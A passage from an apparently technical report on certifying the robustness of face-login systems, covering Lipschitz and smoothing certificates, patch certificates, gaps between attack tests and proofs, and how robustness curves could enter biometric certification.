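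The true constant may be much smaller, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change by their maximum. Better estimates take more computation, and exact answers are harder still. For common networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), deciding exactly whether any change within a budget flips the decision is an NP-complete problem. The known exact methods can become impractical as the network grows, so recent verification programs solve an easier, approximate version and may return "unknown" for an image that is in fact robust. Someone evaluating another company's finished model has few alternatives to such methods. In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) name measuring the Lipschitz constant as the formal alternative to attack tests for such models.

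Developers who train their own model can build it so that L = 1 from the start. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. A layer that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 has a constant of 3. Dividing the whole matrix by 3 lowers the constant to 1, but the layer then shrinks the second direction to a sixth of its size. Many such layers may erase most of the differences between faces. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it. Most activation functions also have a constant of 1, so a stack of orthogonal layers and these activations does too.

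Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the constraint. The developer can add a penalty to the training objective, rewrite each layer so that any parameter values satisfy the constraint, or use an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal. The penalty is the weakest basis for a proof, because training only brings the matrices close to orthogonal. If each of 50 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the product would be 1.64, and a certificate calculated with L = 1 would overstate the provable radius by 64%.

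The constraint also limits which types of network can be used. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input determines the weights that the layer applies to that same input. Some modified versions do, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A vendor whose matcher is a transformer would have to replace the model to obtain a useful Lipschitz certificate.

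### Why ordinary training gives tiny radii

A network with L = 1 may still have certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Paik and colleagues found this when they applied a training method to typical face recognition systems, and they proposed an alternative method that gives large radii.

The cone formula suggests why this can happen. Common training objectives for face recognition reward small angles between images of the same person and large angles between different people, so the length of the feature vector hardly matters. If a developer multiplied all features by 0.01, every angle and every login decision would stay the same, but each certified radius would fall to a hundredth of its value. With L fixed at 1, the network can't compensate by amplifying differences between inputs. Training for certificates therefore has to reward distance from the cone, which depends on both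 the angle and the vector's length. For classifiers, Brau and colleagues describe equivalent objectives, which penalise any image whose score gap is smaller than a chosen radius requires.

*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading face models use training objectives that tie the feature norm to image quality. If a model with L = 1 kept this property, poor images would have small feature norms and small certified radii. An average radius over good photographs would then be a poor guide to the radius for Ben's photograph, since he chooses it himself and could submit a blurred one.

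The verifier could also reject every image with a feature norm below 3. An image with a norm of 0.5 would then have to change by at least 2.5 before the verifier could accept it, whatever its angle. However, the verifier would also reject more honest users with bad cameras.

### From radii to certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single decision. To describe a whole verifier, testers report its certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases it decides correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under an attack. The next table shows five invented pairs of different people, with τ = 70° and L = 1.

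| Pair | Feature norm | Angle θ | Certified radius | Smallest change found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90° | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 80° | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 80° | 1.39 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 95° | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 72° | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Counting the pairs at each budget gives two robustness curves.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
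| Accuracy under attack | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

At 0.5 the two curves meet, so robust accuracy on these pairs is exactly 80%. At 1 it is either 60% or 80%, because pair 2 has neither a proof nor a known attack at that size. At 2 the proof gives no information, and the true value could be anything from 0% to 60%. A certified accuracy of 0% therefore does not mean that attacks succeed, and a better proof method could raise the lower curve without any change to the verifier. As with attack results, a claim about all impostors would need a confidence band.

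Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If Ben's unaltered photograph already matches Anna by mistake, a certificate for that match guarantees only that the mistake persists under small changes to the photograph. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct decisions. Like any robustness curve for impersonation, it still needs to be reported with the false non-match rate.

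Certified accuracy for ordinary classifiers has improved but remains modest. In 2023, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reported 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on ImageNet, the best results at the time for Lipschitz-based certificates. These figures cover changes to the image within a radius of 36/255. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

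In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L = 1 and one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at a radius of 1. Larger models may help with faces too, but these scores cannot be converted into login error rates, because choosing among 1,000 kinds of object is a different task from rejecting all but one stranger in 10,000. Paik and colleagues' implementation is a proof of concept, so their theorem has stronger support than any claim that a certified matcher is ready for use in a bank.

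### Randomised smoothing for a liveness detector

Randomised smoothing works with any existing model, including a transformer. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. The majority answer becomes the decision. The guarantee applies to this smoothed model, not to the original one.

It works because changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the share of copies that the detector calls an attack cannot change much. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the exact limit is known. If the share starts at p, then after a change of ℓ2 size r it is at least

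Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The majority is safe until this value falls to one half, which gives a certified radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, a detector might answer either "live" or "attack" and be certified using noise with σ = 0.25. If it answers "attack" for at least 99% of all possible noisy copies of a spoof image, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 112 by 112 crop, this is about 0.8 grey levels per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels per value. Such heavy noise is a particular problem for presentation attack detection (PAD) because it would probably hide the fine paper texture or faint screen pattern that many detectors depend on. Less noise preserves more of these clues but reduces the radius in proportion.

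The tester cannot run the detector on every possible noisy copy, so the tester has to estimate p from a sample. The calculation is the same as for a clean test with masks. If the detector classifies all n sampled copies as "attack", the lower bound on p at a failure probability of 0.1% is 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all classed as attacks | Lower bound on p | Certified radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
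| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Unlike a laboratory that reuses its masks, a computer draws the noise independently each time, so the formula needs no correction for reused artefacts. But the returns from adding copies diminish quickly, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius by only about half.

With this failure probability, about one certificate in 1,000 may claim too large a radius because the random noise happened to be favorable. Brau and colleagues prefer a Lipschitz certificate because it has no such uncertainty and needs only one run of the network. If a phone took 20 milliseconds per run, testing 10,000 noisy copies would take more than three minutes.

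A login could use fewer copies than the certification test, but this weakens the guarantee. At the edge of the certified radius, the share of "attack" answers may be as low as 50%, and a vote among 100 copies would then be right only about half the time. At half the radius, the share is at least 88%, and a vote among 100 copies would almost never be wrong. A bank that uses 100 copies should therefore rely on a somewhat smaller radius than the certificate states.

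### Smoothing the features themselves

Smoothing also works on feature vectors. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, did this for voices, where a network likewise turns a recording into an arrow and compares it with enrolled templates. Their smoothed feature vector g(x) is the average over noisy copies. For the closest template c₁ and the second closest c₂, they calculate

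φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ ÷ (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

and prove that c₁ remains the closest within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(φ). The angle brackets multiply the two arrows entry by entry and add up the results. If g(x) is equally close to both templates, φ is one half and the radius is zero.

Suppose the two templates are perpendicular, and the average has a component of 0.8 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Then φ is about 0.75, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.17. Even if every noisy copy matched the first template exactly, φ would be only 0.85 and the radius 0.26. The two-answer detector did better because its share of votes could approach 100%.

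The failure probability grows with the number of enrolled people, because the method needs a correct confidence interval for the distance to every template. With K templates and a failure probability α for each statement, Korzh and colleagues give the overall failure probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K + 1). For their smallest group, 118 speakers, and α = 0.001, that is about 11%. A tester who wants 0.1% overall needs a much smaller α and more samples. Korzh and colleagues tried limits of up to 300,000 noise samples per recording. If the two closest templates are still too similar to separate at the limit, the method returns no result. Their charts of certified accuracy cover radii only up to about 0.01, although sound and image radii are not on a common scale.

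These certificates apply to identification, where the system decides which enrolled person a face belongs to. A login only checks whether the face belongs to one particular person. Korzh and colleagues say their method cannot certify this one-to-one verification because the method needs two templates to compare.

This limit does not apply to smoothing in general. Once Anna's template is fixed, the verifier is a model with two answers, "accept" and "reject". A developer can run it on many noisy copies of Ben's image, take the majority answer, and use the formula for the liveness detector unchanged. If the verifier rejects at least 99% of the copies, the radius is again 0.58 for σ = 0.25. However, a matcher that can't recognise anyone through heavy noise would also reject Ben nearly every time and produce a large radius. The result is informative only if the verifier still accepts most noisy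 copies of Anna's own images.

### Certificates for pose, age and glasses

A certificate in pixel units provides little information about robustness to a smile or a turned head, which changes thousands of pixels. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, instead adds the noise to numbers that control facial attributes. This paper is the published version of *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, whose attack curves appeared earlier.

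They used StyleGAN, a program that generates a face from 512 numbers, and five known directions in which those numbers change pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. By looking at many generated faces, they set a limit for each direction up to which the person arguably stays the same. The limits are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. A combined edit counts as preserving identity if

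(pose ÷ 0.5)² + (age ÷ 0.5)² + (gender ÷ 0.2)² + (smile ÷ 0.8)² + (eyeglasses ÷ 0.5)² ≤ 1

Turning the head by 0.3 and changing the smile by 0.4 gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, which is allowed.

For each certificate, Pérez and colleagues used 100 noisy variants to find the most likely identity and 10,000 more to bound its probability, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The computation required limited them to 500 identities, or about five million generated faces for each model and noise level. The attack results in the next table come from 5,000 identities. In both cases, the model had to pick the right person out of 100,000 generated identities.

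| Model | Correct under attack within the limits | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | 0.67 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | 0.58 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% | 0.53 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order. The allowed region extends to 0.8 in the direction of a smile, so a face's certificate can cover the whole region only if its radius is at least 0.8, and the average radii are below that. Pérez and colleagues also tried noise scaled to the five limits, which fits the shape of the region better, but the average radii were even smaller.

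They call the certified accuracy within the allowed region "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models. Their certificates do not establish this, because a missing certificate may mean that a harmful edit exists or only that the proof method is too weak to rule one out. The attacks also targeted the original networks, while the certificates apply to the smoothed ones, so the two columns describe different models. For each network, they report the best results over several noise levels. Each noise level defines a different smoothed model, so a single deployed system would probably do worse than the published curve.

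The guarantee also doesn't fully fit a login. It covers identifying a person among many instead of verifying one claimed identity, although a vote on "accept" or "reject" would work here too. It also covers only faces that StyleGAN can generate, changed in those five directions. For a real photograph of Ben, someone would first need to find 512 numbers from which StyleGAN generates a close copy, and the proof doesn't cover any difference between the photograph and the copy.

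### Certificates for patches

No plausible ℓ2 certificate covers computed spectacle frames. Turning just one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each. The ℓ2 size of that change is √3, or about 1.73, which is more than the radius of 1.71 in the first example.

A certificate for patches can come from counting votes instead. Suppose a verifier divides the face crop into overlapping horizontal bands, each four rows high, with one band starting at each of the 112 rows and the last few wrapping round to the top. A matcher compares each band separately with the same part of Anna's enrolled picture and votes to accept or reject. Glasses frames 20 rows high touch at most 23 of the 112 bands, so they can change at most 23 votes, whatever their colours or pattern.

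The number of votes that the verifier requires determines who benefits.

| Votes needed to accept | Ben stays out if his unaltered image gets at most | Anna in new frames gets in if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 57 of 112 | 33 votes | 57 of the 89 untouched bands |
| 84 of 112 | 60 votes | 84 of the 89 untouched bands |

The proof is exact, needs no random noise and holds for any contrast. Its weakness is accuracy, because a band four rows high contains little of a face. Taller bands would contain more, but a pair of frames would overlap more of them.

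A patch certificate also has to specify the patch's shape as well as its area. A vertical strip about six pixels wide covers the same 5% of the crop as the frames, but it touches all 112 horizontal bands and could change every vote. Vertical bands would withstand the strip but not the frames, which run across most of the face.

### The detector and the complete login

If PAD and the matcher both reject an image and each has a certificate for it, the system's rejection is certified up to the larger of the two radii, because an attacker has to change both decisions to be accepted. The next table uses the radii from the earlier examples, 0.58 for PAD and 1.71 for the matcher.

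| Image | PAD | Matcher | Radius of the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's photograph on a screen | Attack, 0.58 | No match, 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Ben's live face | Live | No match, 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Anna's photograph on a screen | Attack, 0.58 | Match | 0.58 |

The last row covers ordinary spoofs. A guarantee about the matcher adds no protection against them, so the system is exactly as robust as its spoof detector.

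The closest existing method for a detector with a Lipschitz certificate may be one-class classification, in which a network learns from normal examples only and flags everything else as abnormal. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains such networks with L = 1. The score then grows no faster than the distance to the decision boundary, so its absolute value is itself a certified radius. The experiments include CIFAR-10 and certify how well the network separates normal from abnormal images at ℓ2 radii up to 72/255, or about 0.28. A PAD version could learn from live faces alone, without examples of every type of mask. But results on small photographs of animals and vehicles don't show whether live faces differ enough from good spoofs to leave a useful radius.

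Each work discussed here certifies a single model. None certifies a PAD subsystem or the whole chain from the camera to the bank's decision.

The cropping step shows why that chain is hard to certify. The matcher's certificate covers only changes to the aligned crop, but an attacker who injects a video changes the full frame, and a small change there may move the crop. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 5 grey levels, moving the crop by one pixel changes the matcher's input by about 5 grey levels per value, more than twice the certified 2.2. A developer could certify all 25 crops within two pixels of the original position and use the smallest radius, but would still have to prove that no small change to the frame can make the face detector move the crop by more than two pixels.

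## Where do tests fall short of proof, and proofs fall short of security?

A tester who has both attack results and robustness certificates for a verifier can plot them on one graph, and the true robustness curve lies between them. The next table gives invented figures for 1,000 pairs of different people, with ℓ2 budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
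|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (upper estimate) | 98% | 90% | 78% | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Certified accuracy (lower estimate) | 98% | 76% | 50% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Pairs with neither an attack nor a proof | 0% | 14% | 28% | 35% | 27% | 10% |

At a budget of 1.5, the verifier fails on 40% of the 1,000 pairs and provably withstands every change on 25%. The other 35% are undecided, so robust accuracy on the 1,000 pairs could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. The results don't show how the undecided pairs divide, so the midpoint is not a best guess. For all such pairs, the range widens to about 22% to 63% at 95% confidence, if the pairs are independent.

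The two curves bracket the true robust accuracy only if they describe the same model, the same inputs and the same set of changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy in ℓ2 alongside accuracy under attack in ℓ∞. On a colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 1.3 grey levels, so a certificate at that radius gives no lower bound on accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8 grey levels.

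*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 percentage points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a smoothed model that detects network intrusions. However, the paper calculates accuracy under attack only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while it calculates certified accuracy over all inputs. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, 72 of those remain correct under attack, and certificates cover 56. The paper's method would give 90% and 56%, a gap of 34 points. Using all 100 inputs for both measures would give 72% and 56%, a gap of 16 points. The study also used only attacks transferred from a different kind of model, and a stronger attack might have lowered the accuracy under attack.

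### How wide is the gap, and what narrows it?

A tester can also measure the gap by comparing budgets at the same accuracy. In the table, accuracy under attack is 60% at a budget of 1.5, whereas certified accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of about 0.8. For a single image, the equivalent comparison is the ratio of the smallest harmful change an attack found to the certified radius.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared the smallest known harmful change with the certified radius for models that estimate how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Most of the ratios were between 2 and 5, and the average was 3.4. The paper describes this as comparable to image classification, where robustness often exceeds the certified value by a factor of two or more. Face verifiers may have a different ratio. The proof may also be less cautious than a ratio of 3.4 suggests,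 because smaller harmful changes may exist that nobody has found. If the certified radius is 1 and the smallest known harmful change is 3.4, the smallest one that exists could be 1.1 or 3.3.

Better attacks, especially adaptive ones, lower the upper curve, and better proofs raise the lower one. For randomised smoothing, the simplest improvement is to use more noisy copies. The intrusion study used only 200 per input, and according to its paper, using more should narrow the gap. In the earlier smoothing example, 200 unanimous copies would justify a radius of 0.46, compared with 0.80 for 10,000.

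For Lipschitz certificates, the tester can look for a tighter constant. A *local* Lipschitz constant limits how much the network amplifies changes near one image, which may be much less than elsewhere. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that its local estimates gave an average certified radius 6.14 times that from the trivial bound. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the standard certificate for classifiers is already the best possible for someone who knows only the Lipschitz constant and the gap between the scores. Some model with exactly those values changes its decision right at the edge of the certified radius, so proving a larger radius requires knowing more about the model.

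A complete verifier, which either proves that a decision is stable or returns a counterexample, could close the gap. Brau and colleagues point out that each run of the verifier could halve the range of possible radii, but repeated runs take too much computation for large networks. They also describe classifiers whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary. To the extent that training achieves this, the certified radius is the size of the smallest harmful change.

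Closing the gap does not make a model robust, since the two curves could meet at 10%. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier. An input's exact distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate, but it may be tiny. Another model may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it.

### Four inferences that a test leaves open

A bank reading a test report has to infer how the product will behave outside the laboratory. A robustness certificate supports some of these inferences better than others.

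| What the laboratory tested | What the bank wants to know about | Does a robustness certificate help? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks it tried | All attacks | Yes, for every change in the stated set |
| The faces in its sample | All users and impostors | Partly |
| One component | The whole login | Only if the proof covers the other components too |
| Today's version | The next version | No, but a computer can repeat the calculation |

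A proof is most useful for extending a claim from the attacks tried to all attacks within the bound, which no number of failed attacks can do. Paik and colleagues describe their aim as ruling out harmful changes within that bound even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of faces, so it only estimates the certified accuracy for all users. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checked whether models with unusually high certified robustness on one test set kept that advantage on another. The correlation between the two sets was strong for handwritten digits but weak for images of frost on Mars. Certified accuracy measured on celebrity photographs may likewise be a poor estimate of certified accuracy for a bank's customers.

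A verifier can avoid part of this problem by calculating a certificate at every login, which takes only one run of the network if its Lipschitz constant is known. Suppose it accepts an image only if the image matches Anna with a certified radius of at least ε. If Ben gets in with a photograph he altered by no more than ε, his original photograph must also match Anna, because every image within ε of the accepted one does. Changes of this size therefore never help an impostor whose original photograph would not have matched. This holds for every face, whether or not it was in a test.

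The bank still has to run an ordinary false match test to measure how often strangers match without any attack. The rule can also reject honest users whose images fall near the edge of the cone. In the earlier example with an acceptance angle of 70°, Anna's image at 40° to her template has a radius of 2.50 and passes a rule with ε = 1. At 60°, the radius is 0.87, and the verifier rejects her.

Testing has an advantage over proof because it can cover a whole device. A laboratory that holds a mask up to a finished phone tests the camera, the cropping, the detector and the matcher together, including interactions that nobody has modelled. A proof about the matcher covers none of the other parts. Neither covers a bank's procedure for customers who have lost their phone, which someone would have to examine separately.

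A certificate applies to one set of parameters. Even rounding those parameters to make the network run faster on a phone creates a new model that needs its own certificate. In the study of model seeds, models that differed only in their random seed varied in certified robustness, with a standard deviation larger than many of the improvements that researchers report for new methods. A vendor could therefore retrain with the same method and get noticeably worse certified accuracy. If the design of the network guarantees L = 1, the new version keeps that property, and a computer can recalculate the radii for a stored set of images, but a laboratory would have to present its masks again by hand.

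### When a certified detector must call a spoof live

Stability is undesirable when a small change to the image should change the answer. This is not a problem for the matcher with faithful copies, which it should accept. In the example above, Anna's image at 40° has a certified radius of 2.50. A copy that differs from it by 3 grey levels per value is at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.28, so the matcher is certain to accept it. But a more stable matcher also accepts poorer copies of her, which leaves more spoofs for presentation attack detection (PAD) to reject.

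For PAD, suppose a detector correctly classifies a live image of Anna and a spoof of it that are an ℓ2 distance d apart. Every image within the live image's certified radius is classified as "live", and every image within the spoof's certified radius as "attack". These two regions cannot overlap, so the two radii can add up to at most d. The next table applies this rule to a 112 by 112 crop. The last column uses the radius of 0.58 from the earlier smoothing example.

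| Difference between live image and spoof, grey levels per value | Distance d | Largest radius that both images can have | Most that remains for the live image if the spoof has 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | None | None |

If a developer certifies the live image for a radius larger than d, its distance from the spoof, the certificate proves that the detector misclassifies the spoof as live.

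In the last row, an attacker injects an unaltered recording of Anna. The file is identical to one her camera produced, so no detector that uses only the pixels can accept the original and reject the copy. Rejecting the recording requires either protecting the route from the camera to the authentication system or using an unpredictable challenge.

For prints and screens, the limit depends on the smallest distance between a spoof and any image the camera might record of a live person. Two photographs taken a second apart often differ by several grey levels because the head has moved, so most spoofs may be far from every live photograph in a test set. But a very similar live image could exist outside the set. A laboratory could estimate the distance by photographing a face and then its replay from the same position, and comparing the two images after alignment. A better display reduces this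 distance, and therefore the largest radius a correct detector can have.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the same conflict with handwritten digits. They use the term excessive invariance for a model's failure to change its answer when what the image shows has changed. One model they attacked had a proof that at least 87% of test digits would keep their original label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels. They altered digits within that limit and asked 40 people what they saw.

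| Altered digits | Model agreed with the people |
|---|---|
| 100 made by a program | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 12% |

On the 100 digits made by the program, the model still gave the original label 96% of the time, as a model with such a certificate should. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the original label stayed right for every change within the budget, and people often saw a different digit.

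Other defended models had the same weakness. Of the digits the program successfully changed at this budget, an undefended model agreed with people on 51%, while five defended models agreed on 8% to 27%. The changes exceeded what some of the five were designed to resist. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

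A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the original task. By their argument, a suitable measure for liveness would have to place every live image closer to every other live image than to any spoof. Anyone who had one could detect spoofs perfectly by checking whether the nearest known example was live.

Their digit result is less worrying for a face matcher than for PAD. The digit model's budget allowed changes of 102 grey levels, whereas realistic certificates for faces cover at most a few grey levels per value, which is too little to turn a picture of Ben into one of Anna. However, the faint texture of a good print or screen can be that small. Training a liveness detector for a large certified radius may therefore teach it to ignore the texture it needs to detect spoofs.

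### Synthetic faces against a certified matcher

Kim and colleagues also used the generated faces from their attack on Amazon's service to attack the certifiably robust model of Paik and colleagues and four adversarially trained models from the *RobFR* library. They set each model's threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people in Labeled Faces in the Wild would match. One version of the attack used similarity scores from the target, and the other relied on transfer alone. The ranges in the table cover five groups of generated faces, defined by gender or race.

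| Matcher | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack success with the target's scores | Attack success by transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiably robust | 84.0% | 76–91% | 12–39% |
| PGD training, ArcFace | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% |
| PGD training, CosFace | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% |
| TRADES training, ArcFace | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% |
| TRADES training, CosFace | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% |

(PGD training and TRADES are two methods of adversarial training. ArcFace and CosFace are two training objectives for face recognition.)

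The result is consistent with the theorem of Paik and colleagues, because the attack generates new faces instead of making small changes to existing ones. But a bank that took "certifiably robust" to mean "hard to fool" would have chosen the matcher that accepted most of these faces.

A second attack did change existing photographs, again using only the target's scores. It succeeded in 25.5% of cases against the certified model and in 1.6% to 3.7% against the others. The changes had an average ℓ2 size of 6.7 for the certified model. Kim and colleagues note that sizes in this experiment were well above the usual bounds. This attack therefore does not refute the certificate either.

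Kim and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained models resisted the generated faces so well because of how they score similarity. The certified model's threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.231, close to that of ordinary face models, while the four adversarially trained models had thresholds between 0.484 and 0.918. Since all five models accepted 0.1% of strangers, the higher thresholds show that the adversarially trained models give even strangers high similarity scores, not that they are stricter. The attack uses the attacker's own model to interpret the target's scores, so it works best if the two models score faces alike. On this hypothesis, the certified model's scores helped the attacker, while those of the other models misled him.

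The last column of the table supports the explanation, because the attack did better against the adversarially trained models and worse against the certified one when it ignored the target's scores. The 0% figures are a poor estimate of robustness, since an attacker who noticed the problem could switch to a transfer attack and reach 12.2% against one of the adversarially trained models. At the looser threshold that maximised its accuracy, that model accepted 47% to 83% of the generated faces, but also 16.6% of ordinary strangers. The certified model, at its own most accurate threshold, accepted 32% to 67% of the generated faces and 3.2% of strangers.

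The four models that resisted the attack would also be unusable for a login, because they rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. In the earlier *RobFR* results, the library's adversarially trained models were 85% to 91% accurate, but at thresholds that let in far more strangers. Some loss of accuracy is normal for robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust image classifiers were, on average, less accurate on unmodified images than every undefended reference it used. For ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 12.0 percentage points against the best undefended model and 7.6 against undefended models of the same architecture. The certified matcher rejected fewer genuine pairs than the other four, but it still rejected 16%. NIST recommends rejecting less than 5%, at a false match rate ten times stricter.

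The experiment cannot show whether certification itself made the matcher easier to attack, because the certified model also differed from the other four in architecture and training photographs. Testers could make a fairer comparison by training certified, adversarially trained and ordinary versions of the same architecture on the same faces, as far as the methods allow. They would then set each version to the same false match rate and report how many generated faces it accepts and how many genuine users it rejects.

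## How could robustness curves enter a biometric certification?

The certification schemes described earlier limit how often attacks may succeed, but none requires a robustness curve. To use one, a certification body would have to decide which security claim the curve supports and how good it must be to pass. Security engineers call the reasoning that links a claim to its evidence an assurance argument.

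### An invented login, from claim to evidence

The product and test results in this example are invented. A vendor sells a face login for a bank's phone app. The vendor claims that an impostor whose attack needs at most 20 points of attack potential gets into a chosen customer's account within five attempts in at most 10% of cases. It also claims that the login rejects at most 5% of genuine attempts.

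In the threat model, the attacker has stolen the customer's phone and found photographs of the customer online. He can practise on his own phone of the same model, but he does not know the network's parameters. The vendor's argument has four parts.

| Part of the argument | Strength axis | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole login rarely accepts an artefact | Attack potential up to 20 points, and one to five attempts | Worst IAPAR up to each potential | Untested species and attacks above 20 points |
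| PAD detects artefacts | Attack potential up to 20 points | Worst APCER up to each potential | Live attackers who wear something |
| Small computed changes do not make an impostor match | ℓ2 budget from 0 to 2 | Curves from attacks and from robustness certificates | Larger changes, and changes that move the crop |
| Attackers cannot replace the camera's video | None | A search of fixed length for a working route | Routes that the testers missed |

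The next table shows why the vendor cannot calculate the first curve from separate tests of PAD and the matcher. Each species has 150 artefacts, each copying a different customer, and the laboratory presents each artefact once.

| Artefact | Attack potential | PAD passes | Matcher accepts | Whole login accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 2 | 2 | 140 | 1 |
| Video on a tablet | 6 | 5 | 135 | 3 |
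| Paper mask | 12 | 12 | 75 | 6 |
| Computed spectacle frames | 14 | 135 | 8 | 6 |

PAD's worst pass rate is 90%, for the frames, and the matcher's is 93%, for the photograph. Multiplying these rates gives 84%, but the login accepts at most 4% of any species because PAD and the matcher fail on different artefacts. Multiplication can also understate the risk. If PAD and the matcher both pass the same 10% of masks, the login accepts 10%, but the product is only 1%. The laboratory therefore has to measure the whole login directly. The separate curves still help show which part needs repair.

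When the laboratory allows up to five attempts per artefact, the worst count rises from 6 to 8 of 150, or 5.3%. If the artefacts are independent, the 95% upper bound is about 9.4%, so the evidence narrowly supports the claimed 10%.

The matcher's curve contributes much less to the argument. Suppose that at an ℓ2 budget of 1, attacks turn 2% of the impostors' photographs into a match, and robustness certificates rule out a match for 70%. The true share of vulnerable photographs in the test is then between 2% and 30%. But an attacker who can inject video would normally send a recording of the customer, which the matcher should accept. The curve matters mainly if the attacker has to send live video of himself, for example because the system requests an unannounced movement. Even then, a live deepfake might work better than a small perturbation.

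The bank still has to accept or reduce the residual risk. If 1,000 thieves a year used the most successful tested attack, a rate of 5.3% would mean about 53 break-ins, and 9.4% about 94. A payment limit would reduce the loss from each break-in. The claim does not cover a silicone mask at 33 points, so the certificate of conformity should state the 20-point limit next to the result.

### Three pass rules that disagree

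Suppose three other products, P, Q and R, all reject 5% of genuine attempts. For each attack potential, the next table gives the highest success rate of any attack at or below that potential. We ignore sampling error for now.

| Product | Up to 5 points | Up to 10 | Up to 15 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Q | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| R | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

A certification body could judge these curves in at least three ways.

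| Pass rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum error at one strength: 7% at 20 points | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ceiling curve: 1%, 2%, 4% and 7% at the four strengths | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum strength for a first success: none up to 10 points | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The single limit resembles FIDO's limit per species. It passes R even though an easy 5-point attack succeeds one time in 20. A ceiling curve fails R for this, and if the curve ends at the same limit, it is never more lenient than the single test. The first-success rule resembles the Common Criteria practice of failing a product for one repeatable attack within the chosen attack potential. It passes P, which is weak against attacks rated above 10 points.

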